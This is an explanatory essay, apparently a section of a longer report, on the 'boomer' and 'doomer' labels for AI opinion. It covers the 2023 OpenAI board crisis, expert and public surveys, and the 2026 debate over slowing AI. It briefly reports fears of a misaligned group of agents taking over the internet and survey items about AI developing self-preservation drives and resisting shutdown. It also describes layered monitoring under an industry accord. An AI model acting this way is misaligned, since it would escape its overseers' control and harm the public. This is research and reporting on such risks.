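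This pattern was real but had exceptions. The Economist acknowledged that Meta published its models despite being among the largest technology companies, and that Apple barely mentioned AI. More importantly, commercial position cannot explain the dismissal. If it determined what people thought about AI, Altman and the directors should have agreed, since they belonged to the same company, with the same head start and the same proprietary models. The independent directors also owned no shares in the company.

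Other writers told the story in similar terms. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* described Altman's departure as "less a managerial dispute than a religious schism". The investor Vinod Khosla, quoted by Fortune (2023), blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. At the end of the month, CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) concluded that those who favoured accelerating AI research appeared to have won. It also mentioned a competing theory, which several sources had already disputed, that a breakthrough in OpenAI's research had frightened the board.

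The board's silence probably helped the labels spread, because it left readers with no explanation except the two rhyming words. OpenAI published the findings of an inquiry nearly four months later, and much of the most detailed evidence came out in court in May 2026, when journalists had already been using the labels for two and a half years.

### What the directors objected to

The people involved rejected this explanation almost at once. Shear, who had called himself a doomer about AI that August, wrote when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO*, 2023). He said he would not have accepted without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models. Toner (2023) wrote when she resigned that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors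 "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale, which had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. WilmerHale found that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances, and that his conduct did not make his removal necessary. The firm worked for a committee of the new board, which had good reason to play down talk of danger. But Toner, who had been on the losing side, had given much the same account of the motive.

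The complaints behind the word "candid" came out gradually. Toner described several in a podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Others emerged in testimony for Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* covers the complaint most closely connected with safety.

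| What Altman allegedly did | Who alleged it | Connection with AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Released ChatGPT without telling the board, which learned of it on Twitter | Toner | Some, since directors could not assess a product they did not know about |
| Failed to disclose his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund | Toner | None |
| Told Murati, wrongly, that the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review a new model | Murati | Direct |
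| Lied to other directors to push Toner out, after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on safety | Toner | Indirect |
| Set executives against one another | Sutskever | None |

Altman disputes this picture. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, 2026), but the case concerned the company's duties to its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether he misled the directors in 2023.

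Most of these complaints would have worried the board of any company. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". In a document from September 2022, she had objected to constant panic, shifting priorities and pressure to do everything at once and quickly. She objected to the speed because of the chaos it caused for her staff. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, 97.9 WEVE reported from his testimony, which makes a sudden fright over a breakthrough an even less likely cause.

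The directors of an ordinary company would not have gone as far as OpenAI's board did, though. Murati texted Altman that the board members did not care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". According to the employees' letter, the board had suggested that allowing the company to be destroyed would be "consistent with" its mission. Sutskever told fellow directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an article adapted from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025).

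The directors dismissed Altman because they no longer believed him, and their view of AGI made them willing to risk the company over that distrust. He would probably have stayed if he had been just as eager to release products but had kept them informed. Safety was a factor mainly because the directors had to oversee it. A director who learns that the chief executive has misreported a safety review has reason to worry about the next one, even if the model was harmless.

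That connection also explains a later dispute in which the two sides seemed to contradict each other. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Members of the new board replied in the same magazine that the dismissal was not caused by concern about the pace of AI development (Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024)). The former directors could accept that and still think their experience showed that OpenAI was unsafe, because nobody can supervise a company using false information.

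After dismissing Altman, the directors held a call with Anthropic about merging the two companies, which does suggest sympathy with the pessimists. Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported the idea more than he did. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner denied this and also denied having arranged the call. Even if Sutskever remembered correctly, the call took place after Altman had gone, so it is better evidence of whom the directors trusted to replace him than of why they wanted him out.

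### Boomers and doomers inside the company

Hao uses the labels for factions among OpenAI's staff. She began reporting on the company in 2019, and her book draws on interviews with many current and former employees. In Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025), she described boomers, who thought AGI would bring utopia, and doomers, who thought it would destroy humanity. They fought "relentlessly and aggressively" about how quickly to build and release the technology.

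Her account attributes the dismissal to both ideology and distrust. The board leaned towards the doomers and had believed that Altman did too, but he began to look more like a boomer. Around the same time, the directors were discovering that he owned entities they had thought belonged to OpenAI. In her view, the quarrel between the factions made it important to know where Altman stood, and the directors decided they could not rely on what he told them.

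There is good evidence that the groups existed in some form. CJR mentions that Altman wrote to staff about "tribes" in 2019, four years before The Economist's article. A review on Mal Warwick on Books roughly matches Hao's boomers and doomers with the company's Applied and Safety divisions. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control superintelligent AI, resigned and complained that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team. Hao also met a researcher who identified as a boomer, which is rare. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she recalled him saying that once AGI arrived, "Everything becomes perfect."

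Two labels may be too few to describe the factions at OpenAI. Intelligibberish (2026), a blog post about the book, lists three, one that pushed research forward, one that tried to prevent catastrophe and one that wanted to sell products as fast as possible. "Boomer" covers both the researcher who expects utopia and the manager with a sales target, who may have no opinion about utopia. Ftrain's *AI's Hot, Hot Mess* adds that OpenAI developed all the ordinary fiefdoms of a growing technology company. Big Think describes the rift as an argument over whether private investment would corrupt the mission, which someone could fear without expecting AI to kill anybody.

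The employees' letter suggests that the factions did not decide people's loyalties. If they had, the doomers should have stood by the board, but Sutskever signed the letter despite having written a 52-page memo against Altman. He later testified that he signed to save the company from destruction. Neither label would have predicted that Murati would give Sutskever much of the material for his memo, or that she would then lead the signatories calling for Altman's return. Money also mattered. Hao points out that Altman was essential to a pending sale of employees' shares, from which some expected to make millions of dollars, and that a few may already have committed the proceeds to a house.

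The labels describe a real disagreement at OpenAI about how fast to release AI, which ran roughly along team lines. They are a poor guide to what people did in November 2023, when many who disagreed about AGI wanted the company to survive.

### Which was Altman?

Boomers at OpenAI told Hao that Altman was a boomer, and doomers told her that he was a doomer. She puts this down to his skill at telling people what they need to hear. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who also investigated Altman, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that Silicon Valley expects founders to tell different groups conflicting things, but that even there people kept talking about Altman's honesty.

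The two answers alone do not prove deceit. People have called Amodei both a doomer and an accelerationist, and someone with views like his could honestly agree with much of what each faction believes. The directors' separate complaints about what Altman told them are stronger evidence for Hao's explanation.

Altman's public positions have also changed. In 2023 he asked the Senate for regulation. By 2025, Hao notes, he was asking it for a "light-touch approach" so that America could beat China. Read (2023) argued that executives had found talk of extinction useful until it got in the way of investment returns, and predicted that Altman and his peers would grow quieter about it. That prediction seemed right until September 2026, when Altman joined Amodei in calling for a slower pace.

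According to Ortutay and O'Brien, Altman told the court in 2026 that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly to keep AGI out of the hands of any one person, however well-meaning. He was explaining why he had resisted Musk, and Sutskever had made much the same argument about Altman.

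## How commentators sort people, and whether opinion fits two camps

Each faction at OpenAI could claim Altman as its own because people judged him on different questions. Published schemes for sorting people in the AI debate are inconsistent in the same way. Some sort people by how much they fear AI, others by how fast they want it developed, and a few use different questions to define different groups.

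### What the schemes sort by

In September 2026, the news agency AFP described three groups: doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. Africanews carried the article under the unrelated headline *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In AFP's account, doomers warn about AI's dangers, and Dario Amodei best represents those who work in the industry. Accelerationists believe technology's advance is inevitable and good for society, and they get rich from it. The cautious middle consists of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which talk about safety while working to keep regulation light.

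AFP sorts doomers by what they fear, accelerationists by what they want, and people in the middle by how they handle politics. It puts Yann LeCun among the accelerationists, much as The Economist did in 2023, but the only reason it gives is that he dismisses the existential danger. By that test Steven Pinker would also be an accelerationist, although he wants independent oversight of AI.

Reid Hoffman's scheme, from his book *Superagency*, has four types. According to McKinsey's *From doom to zoom in AI*, the consultancy applied them in a survey of 3,002 US employees in October and November 2024. McKinsey defined the types by their views on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images:

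- Doomers (4%) believe it will not align with human values, however people deploy it.
- Gloomers (37%) think that, above all, people need to monitor and control it closely.
- Bloomers (39%) want its makers to develop it in small steps, with advice from a diverse range of people.
- Zoomers (20%) would leave it to the developers, so that it advances as fast as possible.

Three of these statements are policies, and the doomers' is a prediction. An employee who thinks AI will never share human values might want close control for that reason, but McKinsey counts her only once. None of the statements mentions extinction, so the 4% doesn't estimate how many employees fear it. Amodei, the leading doomer in AFP's account, could not honestly choose the doomers' statement, because he thinks careful training can give a model good values.

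The 4% amounts to about 120 people. Of these, 16% said they knew generative AI very well, compared with 67% of the zoomers. Familiarity may make people more enthusiastic about the technology, or enthusiastic people may use it more, and one survey isn't enough to determine which.

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (Texas Public Radio, 2026), a guide from the American broadcaster NPR, rejects the idea of two opposing sides and lists many more factions, including effective accelerationists, the "tech right", the populist right, "safetyists", effective altruists and AI ethicists. The extra groups are useful mainly because they bring in politics. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared together in September 2026 to demand strict limits on AI. Sanders wants an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wants slower development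 and would cut China off from American AI altogether. Bannon's complaints include job losses, child safety and the power of technology companies, none of which requires believing that AI will kill everyone.

The guide's boundaries are hard to apply. It separates effective altruists from safetyists on the grounds that effective altruists mostly provide money, while safetyists do research and campaign. Yet it puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent two decades on research and campaigning, with the effective altruists.

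*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues against a different two-camp division, which sorts people by which harms they think matter most. The "Ethics" camp works on harms such as bias and the mistreatment of workers, and the "Alignment" camp works on the risk of AI escaping human control. Both camps want regulation and distrust technology companies, so an accelerationist would see them as being on the same side.

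Bristow and colleagues' argument against two camps also applies to boomers and doomers. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most useful work, whether anyone can measure intelligence, whether open models are dangerous and whether a race between countries is unavoidable. A person's answer to one of these questions doesn't determine their answers to the others. Bristow and colleagues also warn that sorting can itself cause harm. When people's opinions line up neatly with their group, each side has fewer "surprising validators", members who openly agree with the other side about something and so make its view easier to understand. They accept that opinions on some of these questions may go together, and surveys can measure how strongly they do.

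### Three questions in place of one line

A simple way to test whether opinions fit on a line from boomer to doomer is to ask three questions separately: how capable AI will soon be, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether to slow AI development.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Amodei as expecting AGI in 2026 or 2027. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate of a 10–25% chance that something would go catastrophically wrong for civilisation. He has since said 25%. The same paper quotes Elon Musk calling AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Musk told the investor Nicolai Tangen in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025.

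Emmett Shear stated these views in 2023, before he ran OpenAI for a few days. On a podcast that June, he put the probability of doom between 5% and 50%. In September, he wrote that if AI was moving at a speed of ten, he would prefer a speed of one or two, while a pause would be zero.

| Person | How capable will AI soon be? | How likely is a catastrophe? | Should people slow it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
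| Dario Amodei | Better than people at almost everything within a few years | About 25% | Yes, since September 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Smarter than any one person, on a date that has already passed | A fundamental risk to civilisation | Yes, in 2023 and again in 2026 |
| Jensen Huang | The age of superintelligence has begun | Zero by 2030 | No |
| Yann LeCun | Progress will be gradual, and language models are the wrong route | Effectively zero | No |
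| Emmett Shear (2023) | Dangerous in time, but on no fixed date | 5% to 50% | Yes, sharply |
| Karen Hao, a present-harm critic | AGI is unlikely and far off | Talk of it distracts from harm that AI does now | Yes, in effect, since she prefers specialised AI to ever larger general models |

Amodei, Huang, LeCun and Hao can't be placed in any order on a single line from "boomer" to "doomer" that fits their views on both capability and slowing down. On such a line, each yes-or-no question would divide people at one point, so any question that split these four evenly would produce the same two pairs. But Amodei and Huang agree on the question about capability, against LeCun and Hao, while Amodei and Hao agree on the question about slowing down, against Huang and LeCun.

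Sorting people into two camps obscures which policies they would support and why. LeCun and Hao both doubt that language models are close to human-level intelligence, but LeCun would advise a government to leave developers alone, while Hao would talk about power stations and data workers. Amodei and Hao might both support a limit on enormous training runs while disagreeing about nearly every reason for it.

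Musk's case shows that even three questions leave out an important factor, how people act. He signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and started an AI company the same year. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), he again agreed in September 2026 that it was time to pace development, as did Amodei and Altman. All three run companies that build the technology. A sceptic may call this hypocrisy, though Musk could give Amodei's answer that one company stopping on its own would change little.

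Shear feared AI but welcomed most other technology, so sorting people by their attitude to technology in general puts him with the accelerationists, while sorting them by their attitude to AI alone puts him with the pessimists. His range of 5% to 50% also spans two of Rob Bensinger's categories, "AGI-wary" and "AGI-alarmed". The range is an honest way to express doubt, but no scheme that assigns each person to a single category can show it.

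### Two clusters among 111 experts

Six well-known people show that exceptions exist, but not that they are common. The best evidence for two camps is Severin Field's survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had presented papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

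Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the "AI as a controllable tool" cluster think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that anyone can switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. These beliefs correlated with how soon experts wanted AGI. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement about switching AI off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted AGI rated the statement 1.8.

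These are clusters of statements, however, and Field did not count how many people belonged to each. He linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25. At that threshold, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06), so many people could hold one belief from each cluster. At least a fifth of the experts must have done so, because 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, which adds up to 120%.

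The spread of the answers is also evidence against two extreme camps. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, was between 1.03 and 1.32 for the nine statements. It would have been 2 if half the experts had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, and 1.41 if they had divided evenly among all five answers. The results rule out large groups at both extremes, but not two milder groups, since half the experts choosing 2 and half choosing 4 would give a standard deviation of 1.

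AI safety researchers did differ from the other groups. Their average score on the statement about switching AI off was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. But they made up only 9% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work, so their answers are weak evidence about the whole profession.

Field also asked which ideas from safety research the experts knew.

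| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (almost any goal makes survival and resources useful) | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser) | 8% | 77% |

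He writes in his summary that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and some of the others had also heard of it.

Experts who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but worried people also have more reason to read about the danger. He also gave each expert one of four short passages to read, three about the dangers of advanced technology and one ordinary news story, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

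### What thousands of AI researchers think

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, which asked about worries rather than probabilities. In June and July 2024, 4,260 people who had written papers on AI answered its questions, including an open one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers to that question were about existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4% named alignment and control, which many pessimists would count as the same worry as extinction.

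O'Donovan and colleagues take this as evidence that researchers see AI as a normal technology. It does show that researchers' worries are scattered, since no subject reached 11%. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% may still worry most about something that is already happening. The 3.4% measures researchers' priorities and gives little evidence of how likely they think extinction is.

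The survey's results are hard to fit on a single line from boomer to doomer. About half the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to hold views that sound like each camp's. More of them wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, and more named existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed). Confidence in AI's abilities seems to make some people more eager for it and others more worried.

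The invitations went to 99,516 authors, and the analysis covers about 4% of them. The survey was entirely in English, and more than three-quarters of the researchers worked in universities or research organisations, so staff at the leading companies had little influence on the result.

An earlier survey, run in 2023 by the research group AI Impacts, did ask how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction, or an equally permanent and severe loss of power for the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because most answers were low, with a long tail of much higher ones. Half the answers were 5% or lower, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. On differently worded questions in the same survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers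 saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked a similar question of the audience at a Harvard talk on the subject. Before the talk began, their mean estimate was 50.5%. People who go to such talks are unusual, and so are people who write essays or appear on podcasts about AI. A journalist who mainly meets essayists and podcast guests could sincerely believe that everyone holds one of two extreme views.

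Experts on AI's dangers don't agree on which is worst. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 kinds of risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power, at 23.5%. If the experts had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

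O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study by Bao, Calice and Brossard that sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. The largest group, 40.9%, were ambivalent, seeing a great deal of both. Only 20.6% were positive, and 9.5% were sceptical. A line from boomer to doomer would put the ambivalent scientists in the middle, beside people who expect AI to make little difference, even though the two groups hold very different views.

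### An expert panel that expects disasters and benefits

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. They answered questions for its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) between 19 May and 10 June. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years, which is well short of extinction.

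| AI's progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures are the median expert's probability that AI would cause such a catastrophe. They rise fivefold by 2100 if progress is rapid, so two experts who agree on how dangerous advanced AI would be can still give very different overall estimates if they disagree about how soon it will come.

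The same panel is optimistic in other ways. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. But the experts also gave a higher median probability to an AI disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 (62%, compared with the public's 35%). A single line from boomer to doomer can't show that the experts expected both more good and more harm than the public. In a later round, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panellists thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

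Medians cannot show whether a panel has split in two, because the median can be 10% whether everyone answers 10% or very few people do. The institute's question about AI's importance is more useful here. It uses a scale on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. In spring 2026, 53% of the experts who had also answered in 2025 thought level 8 the most likely for AI by 2040, up from 38% the year before. These experts compare AI with electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. A panel made up of boomers and doomers would have favoured the top of the scale, since both expect AI to change everything.

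Opinions differ widely around that peak. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 2025 on whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and a quarter put it at 30% or less. The institute's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts. The rest was each expert's own uncertainty, which a label like "boomer" or "doomer" does not show.

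The forecasts for AGI show that uncertainty. The institute's strict definition requires a system to beat a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 25% chance of it happening after 2065. The experts answered months before the autumn's results in mathematics, and some would probably choose earlier dates now.

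### What the public thinks

American polls in 2026 look lopsided rather than divided. Most people think AI is moving too fast, many are unsure or content with the pace, and hardly anyone wants it to go faster. The table draws on Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026); the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), on a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC; the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*; and the Politico poll that The Blaze reported.

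| Poll in 2026 | Slower | Faster, or no slowdown | In between or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly | 2% say too slowly | 19% say about right, 16% not sure |
| Politico, September (2,064 adults) | 48% would pause development | 31% would let it continue | 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September (1,277 adults) | 55% call a slowdown a good thing | 13% call it a bad thing | About a third unsure or did not answer |
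| AP-NORC, October | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say too slow | 27% say about right |

The wording of poll questions makes a large difference. In Politico's poll, people who were content with the present pace had to choose between a pause and carrying on, which raised the accelerationists' share to 31%. When pollsters offered "about right" as an answer, that share fell below a tenth. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, a position that a question about a pause can't measure.

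People can think AI is moving too fast without fearing extinction. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times, worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. About eight in ten people in that poll said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

Respondents to Politico's poll were spread across the whole scale when asked whether AI would destroy humanity. Of those polled, 17% thought it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The remaining 37% saw less risk or gave no opinion. The 17% is more than four times the share of doomers in McKinsey's survey of employees, but this doesn't show that doomers became more common, because the surveys asked different groups different questions almost two years apart.

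A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) included strong moral statements on both sides. Almost half of Americans (49.5%) rejected the claim that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, but only 35.6% agreed that, given those benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. Many people evidently accept AI without feeling a duty to build it.

Democrats and Republicans don't form two opposing camps on AI either. AP-NORC found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In a poll for The Economist in late May, YouGov (2026) found a much smaller gap, 71% to 66%. In Politico's poll, 17% of each side expected near-certain destruction. The polls also show no clear pattern by age. Under-30s were more concerned than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, but YouGov found adults under 45 slightly more likely than older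 adults to think the pace was about right.

People who believe in doom also do not necessarily vote on that belief. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. The 25% who thought extinction likely but did not name AI made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Few of them behave like the campaigners whom journalists call doomers. Some may have meant a distant date or thought that no politician could help, and others may have picked an answer to a question they had never considered.

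## "Doomer" as an accusation, and the argument over using the word

In the spring of 2026, few American voters ranked AI among their main concerns. By mid-September, the president, the vice-president and several senators were arguing in public about whether AI might kill everyone. Much of that argument was about the motives of the people warning that it might.

### What happened in September 2026

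The month's slogan, "pacing", came from "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one was needed. Sam Altman was saying something similar by then, although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called him a leading proponent of acceleration. Asked about "deceleration", he said he wouldn't use that word, according to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. "Pacing" avoids the echo of the insult "decel" and implies slowing down in order to finish.

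Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September in seven posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* also quotes him insisting that this was not a marketing stunt. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right about what people there believed, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% (Fortune, 2026).

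Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres. It also suggests a cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it. True warnings can spread that way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether Coxon was right.

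On 12 September, Dario Amodei made his own call in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the July break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because studying the models of that time for signs of dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thought researchers could learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

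His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic would immediately let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. Only the first step was a promise. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that the first step lets outsiders watch what Anthropic does but doesn't slow anything down, and that the second needs an exemption from American competition law.

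Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). He later said that pacing did not mean "stopping". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the call. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed it with a large reservation, because he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wanted "deliberate pacing" and also warned against leaving AI in the hands of a few companies, according to Asianet Newsable.

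On 13 September, reporters asked Donald Trump about the AI slowdown that CEOs had called for days earlier. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him conceding that "we can put guardrails" but blaming "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also phoned Jensen Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the danger "a hoax". JD Vance told reporters that companies begging the government to regulate them felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

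David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March but still chaired the president's council on science and technology, responded to the appeal for a slowdown on X on 13 September. "Go ahead," he wrote, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field, so they could slow down without anyone's permission. If they refused to do so without the regulations they wanted, he said, people would know that the appeal was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop".

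### What followed

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks the safeguards, and a board committee oversees it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it, though it allows that the measures might one day become law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

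The accord resembles Amodei's first step but includes little of his second. On the third, the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

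Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but in December Zvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving them everything it had promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubted that audits would do much to constrain a company that wanted to get around them.

### Who said "doomer", and what they meant by it

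Trump said "hoax", Vance said "Trojan horse" and Sacks wrote "regulatory capture". In September, people writing about the quarrel used "doomer" more than they did. Lichtenberg's headline used it as shorthand for a frightening warning. The website Dossier used it to accuse a network of researchers, executives and donors that had supposedly been seeking control of AI for years.

According to Dossier, the doomers spread panic, follow the ideology of effective altruism, take money from a major donor to Kamala Harris and want a cartel. These charges are hard to reconcile, because someone in a panic believes in the danger and a schemer only pretends to. A movement can contain both kinds of people, but then the accuser needs to say which is which. Coxon does not seem like a schemer, since he told Axios that he had resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower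 gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

People who fear AI also make the charge of cultism. In January 2026 Amodei urged his readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant a belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about the risks. Zvi objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the word was a slur Amodei was using to distance himself from people more worried than he was. Eight months later Amodei complained that his company's warnings got it accused of "doomerism".

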